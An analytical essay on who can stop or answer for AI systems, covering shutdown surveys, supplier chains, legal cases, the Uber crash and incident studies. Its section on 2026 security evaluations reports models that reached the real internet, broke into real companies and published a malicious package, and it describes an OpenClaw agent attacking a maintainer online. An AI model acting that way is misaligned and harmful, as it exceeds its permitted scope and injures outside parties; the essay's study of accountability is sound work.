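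Passing on a warning can be almost as uncomfortable as stopping the work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in industries such as finance and consulting for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise a concern with a boss at least once. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, but a complaints clerk who has a theory about burst pipes might well feel the same.

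Investigators' reports show that a written right to stop work may not be enough. They can't show how often people use that right, because investigators go to places where nobody stopped the job in time. If the insurer's reviewer pauses the model and the claims turn out to be fine, the operations director will ask her why the department missed its five-day target. If she is right, the customers she protected will never know. The insurer could change this by reviewing missed alarms as carefully as unnecessary pauses and holding a drill in which she actually switches the model off.

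### How many organisations could stop an AI system

In early 2026, ISACA asked more than 3,400 people worldwide who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related roles how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Of these, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. In another survey from the same period, of 681 people in Europe, 59% didn't know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

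A privacy officer may not know how fast the operations team can switch a system off, so the survey responses don't justify the European release's suggestion that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour in most organisations. Whether an organisation has practised a shutdown may be a better measure. In ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents reported that their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had such a process at all. People in these jobs would probably have to help in an emergency, so their ignorance matters even if a colleague knows the answer.

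*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports an online survey of 500 US business leaders, all at roughly director level or above in technology organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders have "full independent authority to halt" important or profitable AI projects that fail established safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said halting one requires the board or the chief executive to intervene or approve.

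EY asked business leaders about the formal authority of their governance leaders. Their answers don't show whether any governance leader has ever stopped a profitable project, or what happened to any who did. The question also applies only after someone has established that a project failed. Executives in the same survey reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, so governance leaders may be unable to stop some projects because they don't know about them.

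EY, like ISACA, has a commercial interest in alarming results. The two surveys also used different questions and respondents, so subtracting ISACA's 12% from EY's 50% does not show how many people have the right to stop a system but no practised way of doing it.

### The cost of stopping too often

Managers have good reasons to limit who can stop a system. Pausing the insurer's model means staff must process claims by hand, and customers with a flooded kitchen wait longer for their money. If the insurer has dismissed most of the people who used to do this work, the wait may be very long. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore alarms, so they respond more slowly to a real fault. A manager who dislikes the project could also abuse the right to stop it.

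These costs are a reason to compare the two possible mistakes, and the comparison often favours stopping. A pause is worth its cost when

probability that the fault is real × daily harm if it is > daily cost of the pause

If the model wrongly refuses 30 customers a day and each loses £400, the harm is £12,000 a day. If a full pause costs £2,000 a day in overtime and delay, it is worth pausing whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 17%, even though most pauses at that level would be unnecessary. A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that people stop too easily. OpenAI has paused training and evaluation that involve tool use for its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards, although most of those runs would presumably have harmed nobody.

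The cost of a pause also depends on how much the organisation pauses. The insurer could let the model keep paying claims and send only its refusals to human assessors. If that costs £500 a day, a 5% chance of a real fault is enough to justify it. *The Toyota Way* (Liker, 2004) describes a similar practice in Toyota's factories. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to look while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem before the car reaches a fixed point.

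Some systems, such as one that controls a chemical process, are dangerous to switch off suddenly and need a safe state to fall back to before anyone gets a switch. For the claims model, the insurer could let the reviewer pause refusals for 24 hours on her own authority and let only the risk officer end the pause early or extend it. The operations director then could not turn refusals back on the next morning. The reviewer would first need access to the switch, which the developer controls.

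## When several organisations share the work

The insurer's reviewer can't switch off refusals because another company controls the switch. Suppose the software company that sold the claims model built it on a general language model rented from an AI laboratory, and the insurer hired a contractor to connect the product to its payment system and mail server. Four organisations would then contribute to every refusal letter.

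| Organisation | What it knows | What it can change | What it may assume others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How the language model did in general tests, and when a new version is due | The language model, for every customer at once | The software company tests each version on insurance claims |
| Software company | Its instructions to the model, and the score below which a claim fails | The instructions, the score and the switch for automatic refusals | The laboratory announces changes that matter, and the insurer reads the refusals |
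| Contractor | Which accounts the agent uses, and what the logs record | Connections and permissions | The insurer approved the permissions, and somebody reads the logs |
| Insurer | Its policies, its customers and their complaints | Which claims go to the agent, and what the contracts require | The software company tested the product on winter claims |

In November the laboratory releases a new version of its model and announces, truthfully, that it follows written rules more closely. The software company reruns its standard test on 500 old claims, all from summer, and the new version passes. The contractor confirms that letters still go out. The insurer receives a notice headed "routine maintenance". The new version then applies an exclusion for gradual leaks to claims for pipes that froze overnight and dripped until morning. Each organisation did the check that seemed to fit its own job,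 but none of them tested the new version on a claim for a frozen pipe.

Extra organisations, like extra approvers, may add no protection if each relies on the others. Suppose an organisation that believes it is the only check would catch a given fault half the time. Four such organisations, checking independently, would catch it about 94% of the time. If each relaxes because three others are also checking, and catches the fault only 15% of the time, the four together would catch it about 48% of the time.

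Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that an AI service is often the joint product of several organisations linked by flows of data, so studying only one of them can't explain what the service does. They use the phrase "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see who else is involved. The insurer has contracts with the software company and the contractor, but it may not know which laboratory's model reads its claims. They also note that a few large companies supply many others. The same November update might therefore affect a dozen insurers, none of which could negotiate over it.

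Gaps can also open between departments of the deployer. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* argues that government IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement staff each have a formal mandate, but that none of these mandates covers frontline employees' use of AI tools. Procurement staff check the price and the supplier's stability, but the contract doesn't establish who answers for risks specific to AI. The paper bases this account on earlier literature and leaves testing it to later research.

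### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026, four AI developers found a gap of this kind in work they had given to the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models for security risks before release. In one type of test, a model must break into a fictional company inside a simulated network and find a piece of hidden information. In a small number of runs, the models could reach the internet, and some of them entered real companies' systems.

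Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account by a developer. Irregular, the evaluation partner, had built the test environment and chosen the fictional company. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. That was false, "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular controlled the network Anthropic had described, and neither company knew the description was wrong.

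The fault came to light because OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident on 21 July, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began going through 141,006 of its own test runs, and by 24 July it had found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. It told Irregular and began contacting those organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April. Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

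Irregular then warned its other clients. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 29 July and published an account on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case the next day, after a press report. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

The developers explained the same fault differently. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". The July post also used the word "misconfiguration",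 but the later wording leaves out the misunderstanding, which was the part that involved Anthropic.

Google blamed nobody by name. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. But it had already got in by then, so the checks limited the damage but did not keep the model inside the test.

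| Developer | Who set up the test | How the developer learned of the fault | What it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and a misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular told it on 29 July | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | Irregular |
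| Google | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | Nobody by name |

The companies' accounts don't identify who was supposed to confirm that the network was closed. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet carefully before the tests began, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. OpenAI listed what it would now review with its outside testers, including how they agree on the scope of a test, who assesses requests for internet access, when a test should stop and how incidents are reported. Each of these is a decision right that a contract could have assigned beforehand.

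Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. That makes them hard to find by reading records. If somebody at Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six with an incident. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machines would have been quicker, and would have revealed the open connection even if no model had ever used it.

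### One issue or several

Irregular says all the public disclosures concern "the same underlying issue", which came from a single test scenario. The scenario's fictional company had a name that matched a real web address, and some models went to the real site. Irregular blames "human oversight" for the match, but adds that the address wasn't widely known and that somebody can register a matching address after a test is designed.

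The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that these are three different explanations. The first is a mistake, the second a limit on what anyone could have found, and the third bad timing. Irregular doesn't say which applied here. Its promise to keep rechecking names would mainly help with the third.

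Anthropic's account also conflicts with the claim of a single scenario, because it describes three incidents that each involved a different scenario. Only the first began with the matching name, so a better choice of name would have prevented only that one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site after finding a reference to a package that didn't exist. In the third, it looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one. All three incidents involved the open connection.

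Outsiders had trouble learning how many companies were affected. When Martin asked on 7 August whether the fault had affected other clients, Irregular declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It has since confirmed that it told the relevant developers in late July, and Google was one of them. Irregular wrote in its August report that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly first, but Google did not comment until September. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality. If so, the contractor knew the full list but left each announcement to the client concerned.

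Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be a matter of what models can do. The supplier explanation fits how the models got online, but it fits less well with what they did there, since one Claude model stopped when it realised its target was real and an older one carried on.

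The UK's AI Security Institute ran a test itself, starting on 25 July, and deliberately gave the models internet access. According to OpenAI, some models acted outside the permitted network, and the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute hadn't told the models how they could use the internet, so a single organisation can also leave a boundary unstated. But the people who ran the test were also watching it, and they noticed the problem after about three days, compared with roughly three months in Anthropic's earliest case. The unusual transfers may also have made the institute's case easier to spot.

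Testing contracts usually list the permitted targets and the conditions for stopping, on the assumption that the tester's own equipment works as both sides believe. As a remedy, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security buyers, suggests asking whether a tester that discovers a faulty setup three months later can tell which clients' runs it affected. That would help clients learn about a fault afterwards. To prevent the fault, the contract would also have to name who checks the connection before the first run.

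### Many hands and other barriers

Bovens's "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. People often blame whoever is at the top, but that person may have had no way of knowing what happened below. If they blame the whole group instead, no individual has to explain anything.

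Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they had a good excuse. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known. That test is difficult to apply to the 2026 evaluations because it depends on who had a duty to find out. Anthropic's ignorance would be easier to excuse if Irregular had promised it a closed network, and harder to excuse if Anthropic had agreed to check the network.

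Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three more barriers. People treat bugs as unavoidable, so a failure caused by one seems to be nobody's fault. They also blame the computer. And companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does, usually in the licence. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors, poor safety engineering and the manufacturer's slow response to reports from hospitals all contributed.

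"Misconfiguration" can work as an excuse, as "bug" did in 1996, because it describes the state of a machine and leaves out whoever set it up or failed to check it. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected the excuse in a letter about the Meta incident, writing that misconfigurations with testing partners "are unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring filter

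In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to blame its website's chatbot for giving a customer wrong information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website explaining that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, and Air Canada refused.

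The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees.

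The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning would help a customer of the insurer. Moffatt had dealt with Air Canada, so Air Canada had to pay, and he didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. If a supplier was at fault, the airline could pursue it separately. The tribunal explained less about the mistake itself, because the airline gave it no information about how the chatbot worked.

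In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software vendor for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday, where Mobley had never applied for a job, replied that the employers make the hiring decisions and that it only supplies the software.

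In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, let the main claims go ahead. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Workday could count as one because, on Mobley's account, employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, the rejection of applicants. The judge saw a risk that if employers could delegate rejection to a vendor the law didn't reach, an applicant might have nobody to sue for the way the software worked.

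In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that its customers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday is responsible for the rejections.

Moffatt dealt with one company, but an applicant like Mobley faces a hundred employers and a vendor. Each employer may know little about how the screening works, while the vendor knows more but says it makes no decisions. The agency argument places the duty on whoever has real authority over the rejection. This argument could be harder to apply if employers set their own criteria and Workday only carries them out, because the employers would then have more of that authority. Statutes can assign these duties in advance, whereas Mobley had to argue for them in court.

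### Can accountability be impossible?

A court can hold an airline or a software vendor to account because it can identify the company. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, companies and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability. In these arrangements, nobody can fill the role of the accountable actor in Bovens's definition of accountability.

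The researchers searched one database for papers about AI and unaccountability. They screened the 472 results, followed citations, and analysed 15 papers. They then used 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally collected for a wider project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven were legal specialists, and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. The researchers derived 20 conditions in nine categories from the papers and interviews, and turned each condition into a question.

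They tested the questions on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

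| Category | What it means | Conditions found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across people, companies and other agents, or a company is too powerful to hold to account | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or jail the actor | 3 of 3 |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people who build and run systems don't know them | 2 of 2 |
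| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace its cause | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand or learn from consequences | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system acts too fast for oversight, or changes until the oversight no longer fits | 2 of 2 |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame, defer to the system, treat it as a person, or hold responsibility without power | 3 of 4 |
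| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit or speed comes before accountability | 0 of 1 |

That makes 17 of 20. Nguyen and colleagues also describe how the categories contribute to one another. For instance, involving more organisations makes it harder to trace a fault and easier to blame a supplier.

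The evidence for all this is thin. One researcher coded all 27 transcripts. The others reviewed the results in meetings, but nobody measured whether a second coder would have sorted the passages the same way. The paper's reason is that such measures suit a fixed list of categories, and this list was still changing. Other researchers might still have produced a different nine categories. The category that fits the insurer's risk officer, responsibility without power, rests on only six passages, three from the papers and three from the interviews.

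OpenClaw is also a single case, and an extreme one. The paper describes it as the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind and acknowledges that this may partly explain the high count. Without scores for ordinary systems, it is hard to know whether 17 is unusual. Some of the questions would count against any AI system in use today, namely whether the actor has legal personhood, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can learn from consequences. An ordinary household appliance would also fail all three, yet people can sue its manufacturer.

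The paper's claim that "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability" depends heavily on its definition of a configuration as the arrangement of people, systems and rules. If the insurer appoints an owner for its claims agent and that owner can be called to account, the insurer has changed the configuration, so its success doesn't count against the claim. This makes the claim hard to disprove and much less alarming than it first sounds.

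Nguyen and colleagues recognise that changing the arrangement can restore accountability. They place their conditions on a scale of how hard they are to fix. At the easy end, an organisation can fix confused responsibilities with existing measures, such as a clear allocation of duties. Most conditions lie in the middle and need new rules or incentives, which the people who benefit from the present ones may resist. Accountability is unachievable only at the far end, because no AI system can experience punishment or remorse. Even there, the law can make a person or company liable regardless of fault, or restrict where the system may operate. The tribunal in Moffatt's case reached a similar result without new legislation, by holding the airline responsible rather than the chatbot.

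The volunteer who maintains matplotlib had no organisation like Air Canada to complain to. If people had been required to register the agents they run, he might have found out who ran this one. Registration would not have taken the attack down or stopped the agent from writing another, because OpenClaw has no central off switch and its licence permanently allows anyone to use the software.

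## How much harm comes from the organisation and how much from the model

When people, companies and software have all contributed to a harm, one way to compare their parts is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if just one of them had been different. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Applying it to an AI system means asking whether the harm would have occurred with a better model, and whether it would have occurred with the same model but clearer authority.

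The answers can combine in four ways, shown here with wrongful refusals at the insurer.

| | Clearer authority would have prevented it | Clearer authority would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A better model would have prevented it | The model misreads burst-pipe claims for weeks because nobody can suspend it | The model misreads a clause so obscure that every human assessor misses it too |
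| A better model would not have prevented it | The model correctly applies last year's policy, which nobody had the job of replacing | A surveyor's report gives the wrong cause for a leak, and nobody could have known |

The test's result depends on what counts as "better" and "clearer". It is more useful to compare what happened with something the insurer could have had, such as the best model on sale at the time or the arrangements at a well-run competitor. A perfect model would prevent almost every wrongful refusal, and so would a perfect manager, so comparing against perfection would put nearly everything in the top left.

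People can also ask only the question that suits them. Amazon defended its coding agent by saying that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, which addresses the agent's authority but not whether the model was also at fault.

The test fails when either of two faults would have caused the harm alone. Suppose the model misreads a claim, and the claims department also has a mistaken standing instruction to refuse claims of that kind. The claim would still be refused if only one fault were corrected, so by this test neither fault caused the harm. An investigator then has to consider what would have happened if both had been corrected.

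### Why shares of blame are a convention

For harms that begin with a model's mistake, a simple formula shows how the parts combine:

probability of harm = model error × error missed × not stopped in time

"Error missed" is the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake by the model. "Not stopped in time" is the chance that nobody else catches a missed mistake before it does harm. If the model's error rate is 0.02 and these two chances are 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of harm is 0.004 per claim. In a week of 1,000 claims, the model gets 20 wrong, the reviewer misses 10 of those, and 4 do harm.

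Halving any one of the three factors reduces the harm from 4 claims a week to 2, and reducing any one to zero prevents all of it. In that sense each factor is responsible for 100% of the harm, so their shares add up to 300%.

Splitting harm into shares that add up to 100% requires a counting rule. Suppose the insurer halves both the model's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer misses, so that harms fall from 4 a week to 1. If the insurer counts the model's improvement first, the model gets credit for 2 of the 3 prevented harms and the reviewer for 1. If it counts the reviewer's first, the credit is reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each 1.5, which seems fair but is still a choice. A claim that 60% of a harm was organisational therefore means little unless it comes with the counting rule used.

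A manager deciding what to fix can ignore the shares of harm and compare the cost of each fix. If a more accurate model costs £200,000, a pause button that halves the last factor costs £5,000, and each prevents two harms a week, the button is the better purchase, even if everyone agrees that the model is to blame.

The formula is less reliable for forecasting because changing one factor can change the others. For example, reviewers may check less when the model improves, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts.

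| | Model error | Error missed | Not stopped in time | Harms per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Model ten times better, reviewers unchanged | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model ten times better, reviewers relax | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Model twice as good, reviewers relax | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

When the reviewers relax, the tenfold better model still reduces harm by a factor of about 5.6, rather than 10. Even if everybody stopped checking, harm would be 2 per 1,000 claims, half of what it is today. But with these numbers, a model less than five times better could cause more harm than the old one does today if all checking stopped.

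The insurer may also use the model more if the improved version does well. If it sends the model ten times as many claims and the reviewers check them less carefully, the number of customers harmed each week rises from 4 to about 7.

The factors also don't divide neatly between model and organisation. The model's error rate in December is partly a result of the organisation's decision to approve it without testing it on winter claims. The formula also leaves out harms that occur without a model error, such as those caused by Robodebt.

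### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had recordings of what the car's sensors detected and where its operator was looking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

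| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she is standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
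| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

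Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes or so before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

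Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Uber recorded its operators with a camera in the cabin, and over ten months it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones. But it rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after somebody had reported a problem. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings.

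Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands.

The investigation makes it possible to apply the counterfactual test to several of these failings.

| What might have been different | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software as of September 2018 | The car starts braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and there is no collision | Uber's simulation |
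| Volvo's emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other 3 | Volvo's simulation |
| An attentive operator | No collision, or a less severe one | The NTSB's judgement |
| A second operator, or regular checks of the recordings | Unknown, though either might have stopped the phone use | Nobody has tested it |

The simulations came from companies that each had a product to defend, and Volvo's assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Even so, better software would probably have saved Herzberg, and so would using the emergency brake already in the car. Both the model and the organisation therefore meet the test for causing her death, and there is no way to calculate how much of the harm came from each.

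The NTSB's conclusion does not divide the harm between the organisation and the model, though it is easy to misread that way. The probable cause it named was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

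The NTSB does not assign fault, so "probable cause" does not mean the largest share of blame. Its recommendations are a better guide to where it thought change would help, and all six went to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber.

The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian appears among the findings as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed, but not in the probable cause or the list of contributing factors. This placement makes sense because the system was unfinished, and Uber expected it to make mistakes and relied on other protections. It would make less sense for a finished product sold as reliable.

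Only part of Uber's failing concerned decision rights. The company had no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risk, and the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager. That is the combination Fama and Jensen warn against, because the same person benefits from putting more cars on the road and judges whether it is safe. Uber's managers also seldom watched the recordings they had, even though their authority was clear. They could dismiss anyone who used a phone, and had done so nine times.

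### What a study of 480 incidents can show

Few AI harms get an investigation like Uber's, so most researchers work from news reports. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. They compared each incident with duties in the European Union's AI Act and data protection law, and in a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. They report that 91.5% of the incidents lacked accountability structures, and that internal monitoring had detected the problem in only 24 incidents (5%).

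The method behind these figures can't support a claim that unclear authority causes nine in ten AI harms. Mumtaz and colleagues used a program to search the reports for keywords, and for accountability structures it looked for words about responsibility and investigation. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to explain who in the police department approved the software, so a department with excellent arrangements could score the same as one with none. A report that prosecutors had opened an investigation might even count in the organisation's favour.

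The researchers say that missing public evidence may reflect either a real failure or a limit of the reporting. Their summary table nevertheless describes accountability structures as "91.5% absent", which treats unreported structures as if they did not exist.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the 91.5% of reports that didn't mention accountability structures has anything to do with harm. Press coverage of AI systems that harmed nobody might omit them just as often. If it omitted them much less often, that would show a link, but a researcher would still have to rule out other explanations, such as better-run organisations buying better models.

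Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents that organisations detected themselves and incidents that outsiders detected. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. But they used the detection method as one of two criteria for coding compliance with that duty, and internal detection is itself evidence of monitoring, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. Under the NIST framework, where monitoring is one of five items they coded, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

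They acknowledge that 24 incidents are few, that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that problems fixed internally seldom reach the database. An analysis cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this last limitation matters. People reported 38.3% of the incidents it covered in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents were probably different in kind from the ones that make the news, but a researcher who looked only at press reports would have missed most of what the monitors found.

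### How other incident studies record causes

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting causes. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. Two people read each incident and chose the one failure most directly involved in the harm.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment | 779 | 59% |
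| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

This finding depends on another counting rule, which gives each incident a single code, and some of those codes could easily have gone the other way. It is therefore weaker support than it looks for the view that organisations matter more than models. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a model failure, although they write that the severity came from the procedure around the error, which in their account had no human confirmation step. (Press reports said that school security staff had checked the alert and cancelled it, but that the principal, unaware of this, still reported it.) They put Snap's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, in the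 organisational group, although a better model might have declined those conversations.

The organisational group is also much broader than decision rights. Of its 779 incidents, 398 involved a system that broke the norms of its setting, 227 involved a breach of rules or regulations, and 146 involved over-reliance or a misleadingly human design. The remaining 8 cover everything else in the group, including inadequate oversight. Unclear authority may be an underlying cause of many of the other 771, but it can't be identified from the codes.

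The two readers also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional and make no causal claims.

Other studies use definitions that determine the answer before any incidents are counted. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' concerns with 874 incidents and defines a failure as an AI component behaving in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way. Under that definition, a system that faithfully applies an unlawful rule may not count as a failure. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 news articles but classifies responses to incidents rather than their causes.

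Incident reporting forms differ in the same way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, one scheme in the AI Incident Database lists only technical causes. On the OECD's proposed form, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose options such as human error and over-reliance. The European Commission's template consists mostly of open questions about what went wrong. If a hospital reported the same incident on all three forms, the reports could appear to describe different problems.

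To find out whether authority was unclear, an investigator would need records that newspapers rarely see. Sidhu and colleagues list some of them, including records of the risks an organisation had accepted, who oversaw the system, how approval and escalation were supposed to work, and what changed after launch.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that press reports contain too little detail to explain why systems fail. They mention one exception, a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk, many of them organisational, behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. That study was possible because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

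Richards and colleagues used the database to study what happened after each of 962 incidents. They found that accountability was no more likely when the responsible party could be identified. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system led to few or no formal responses. Deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify led to the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is biased, but the result is a reason not to assume that having a named owner is enough to ensure accountability.

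### Failed projects and harmed people

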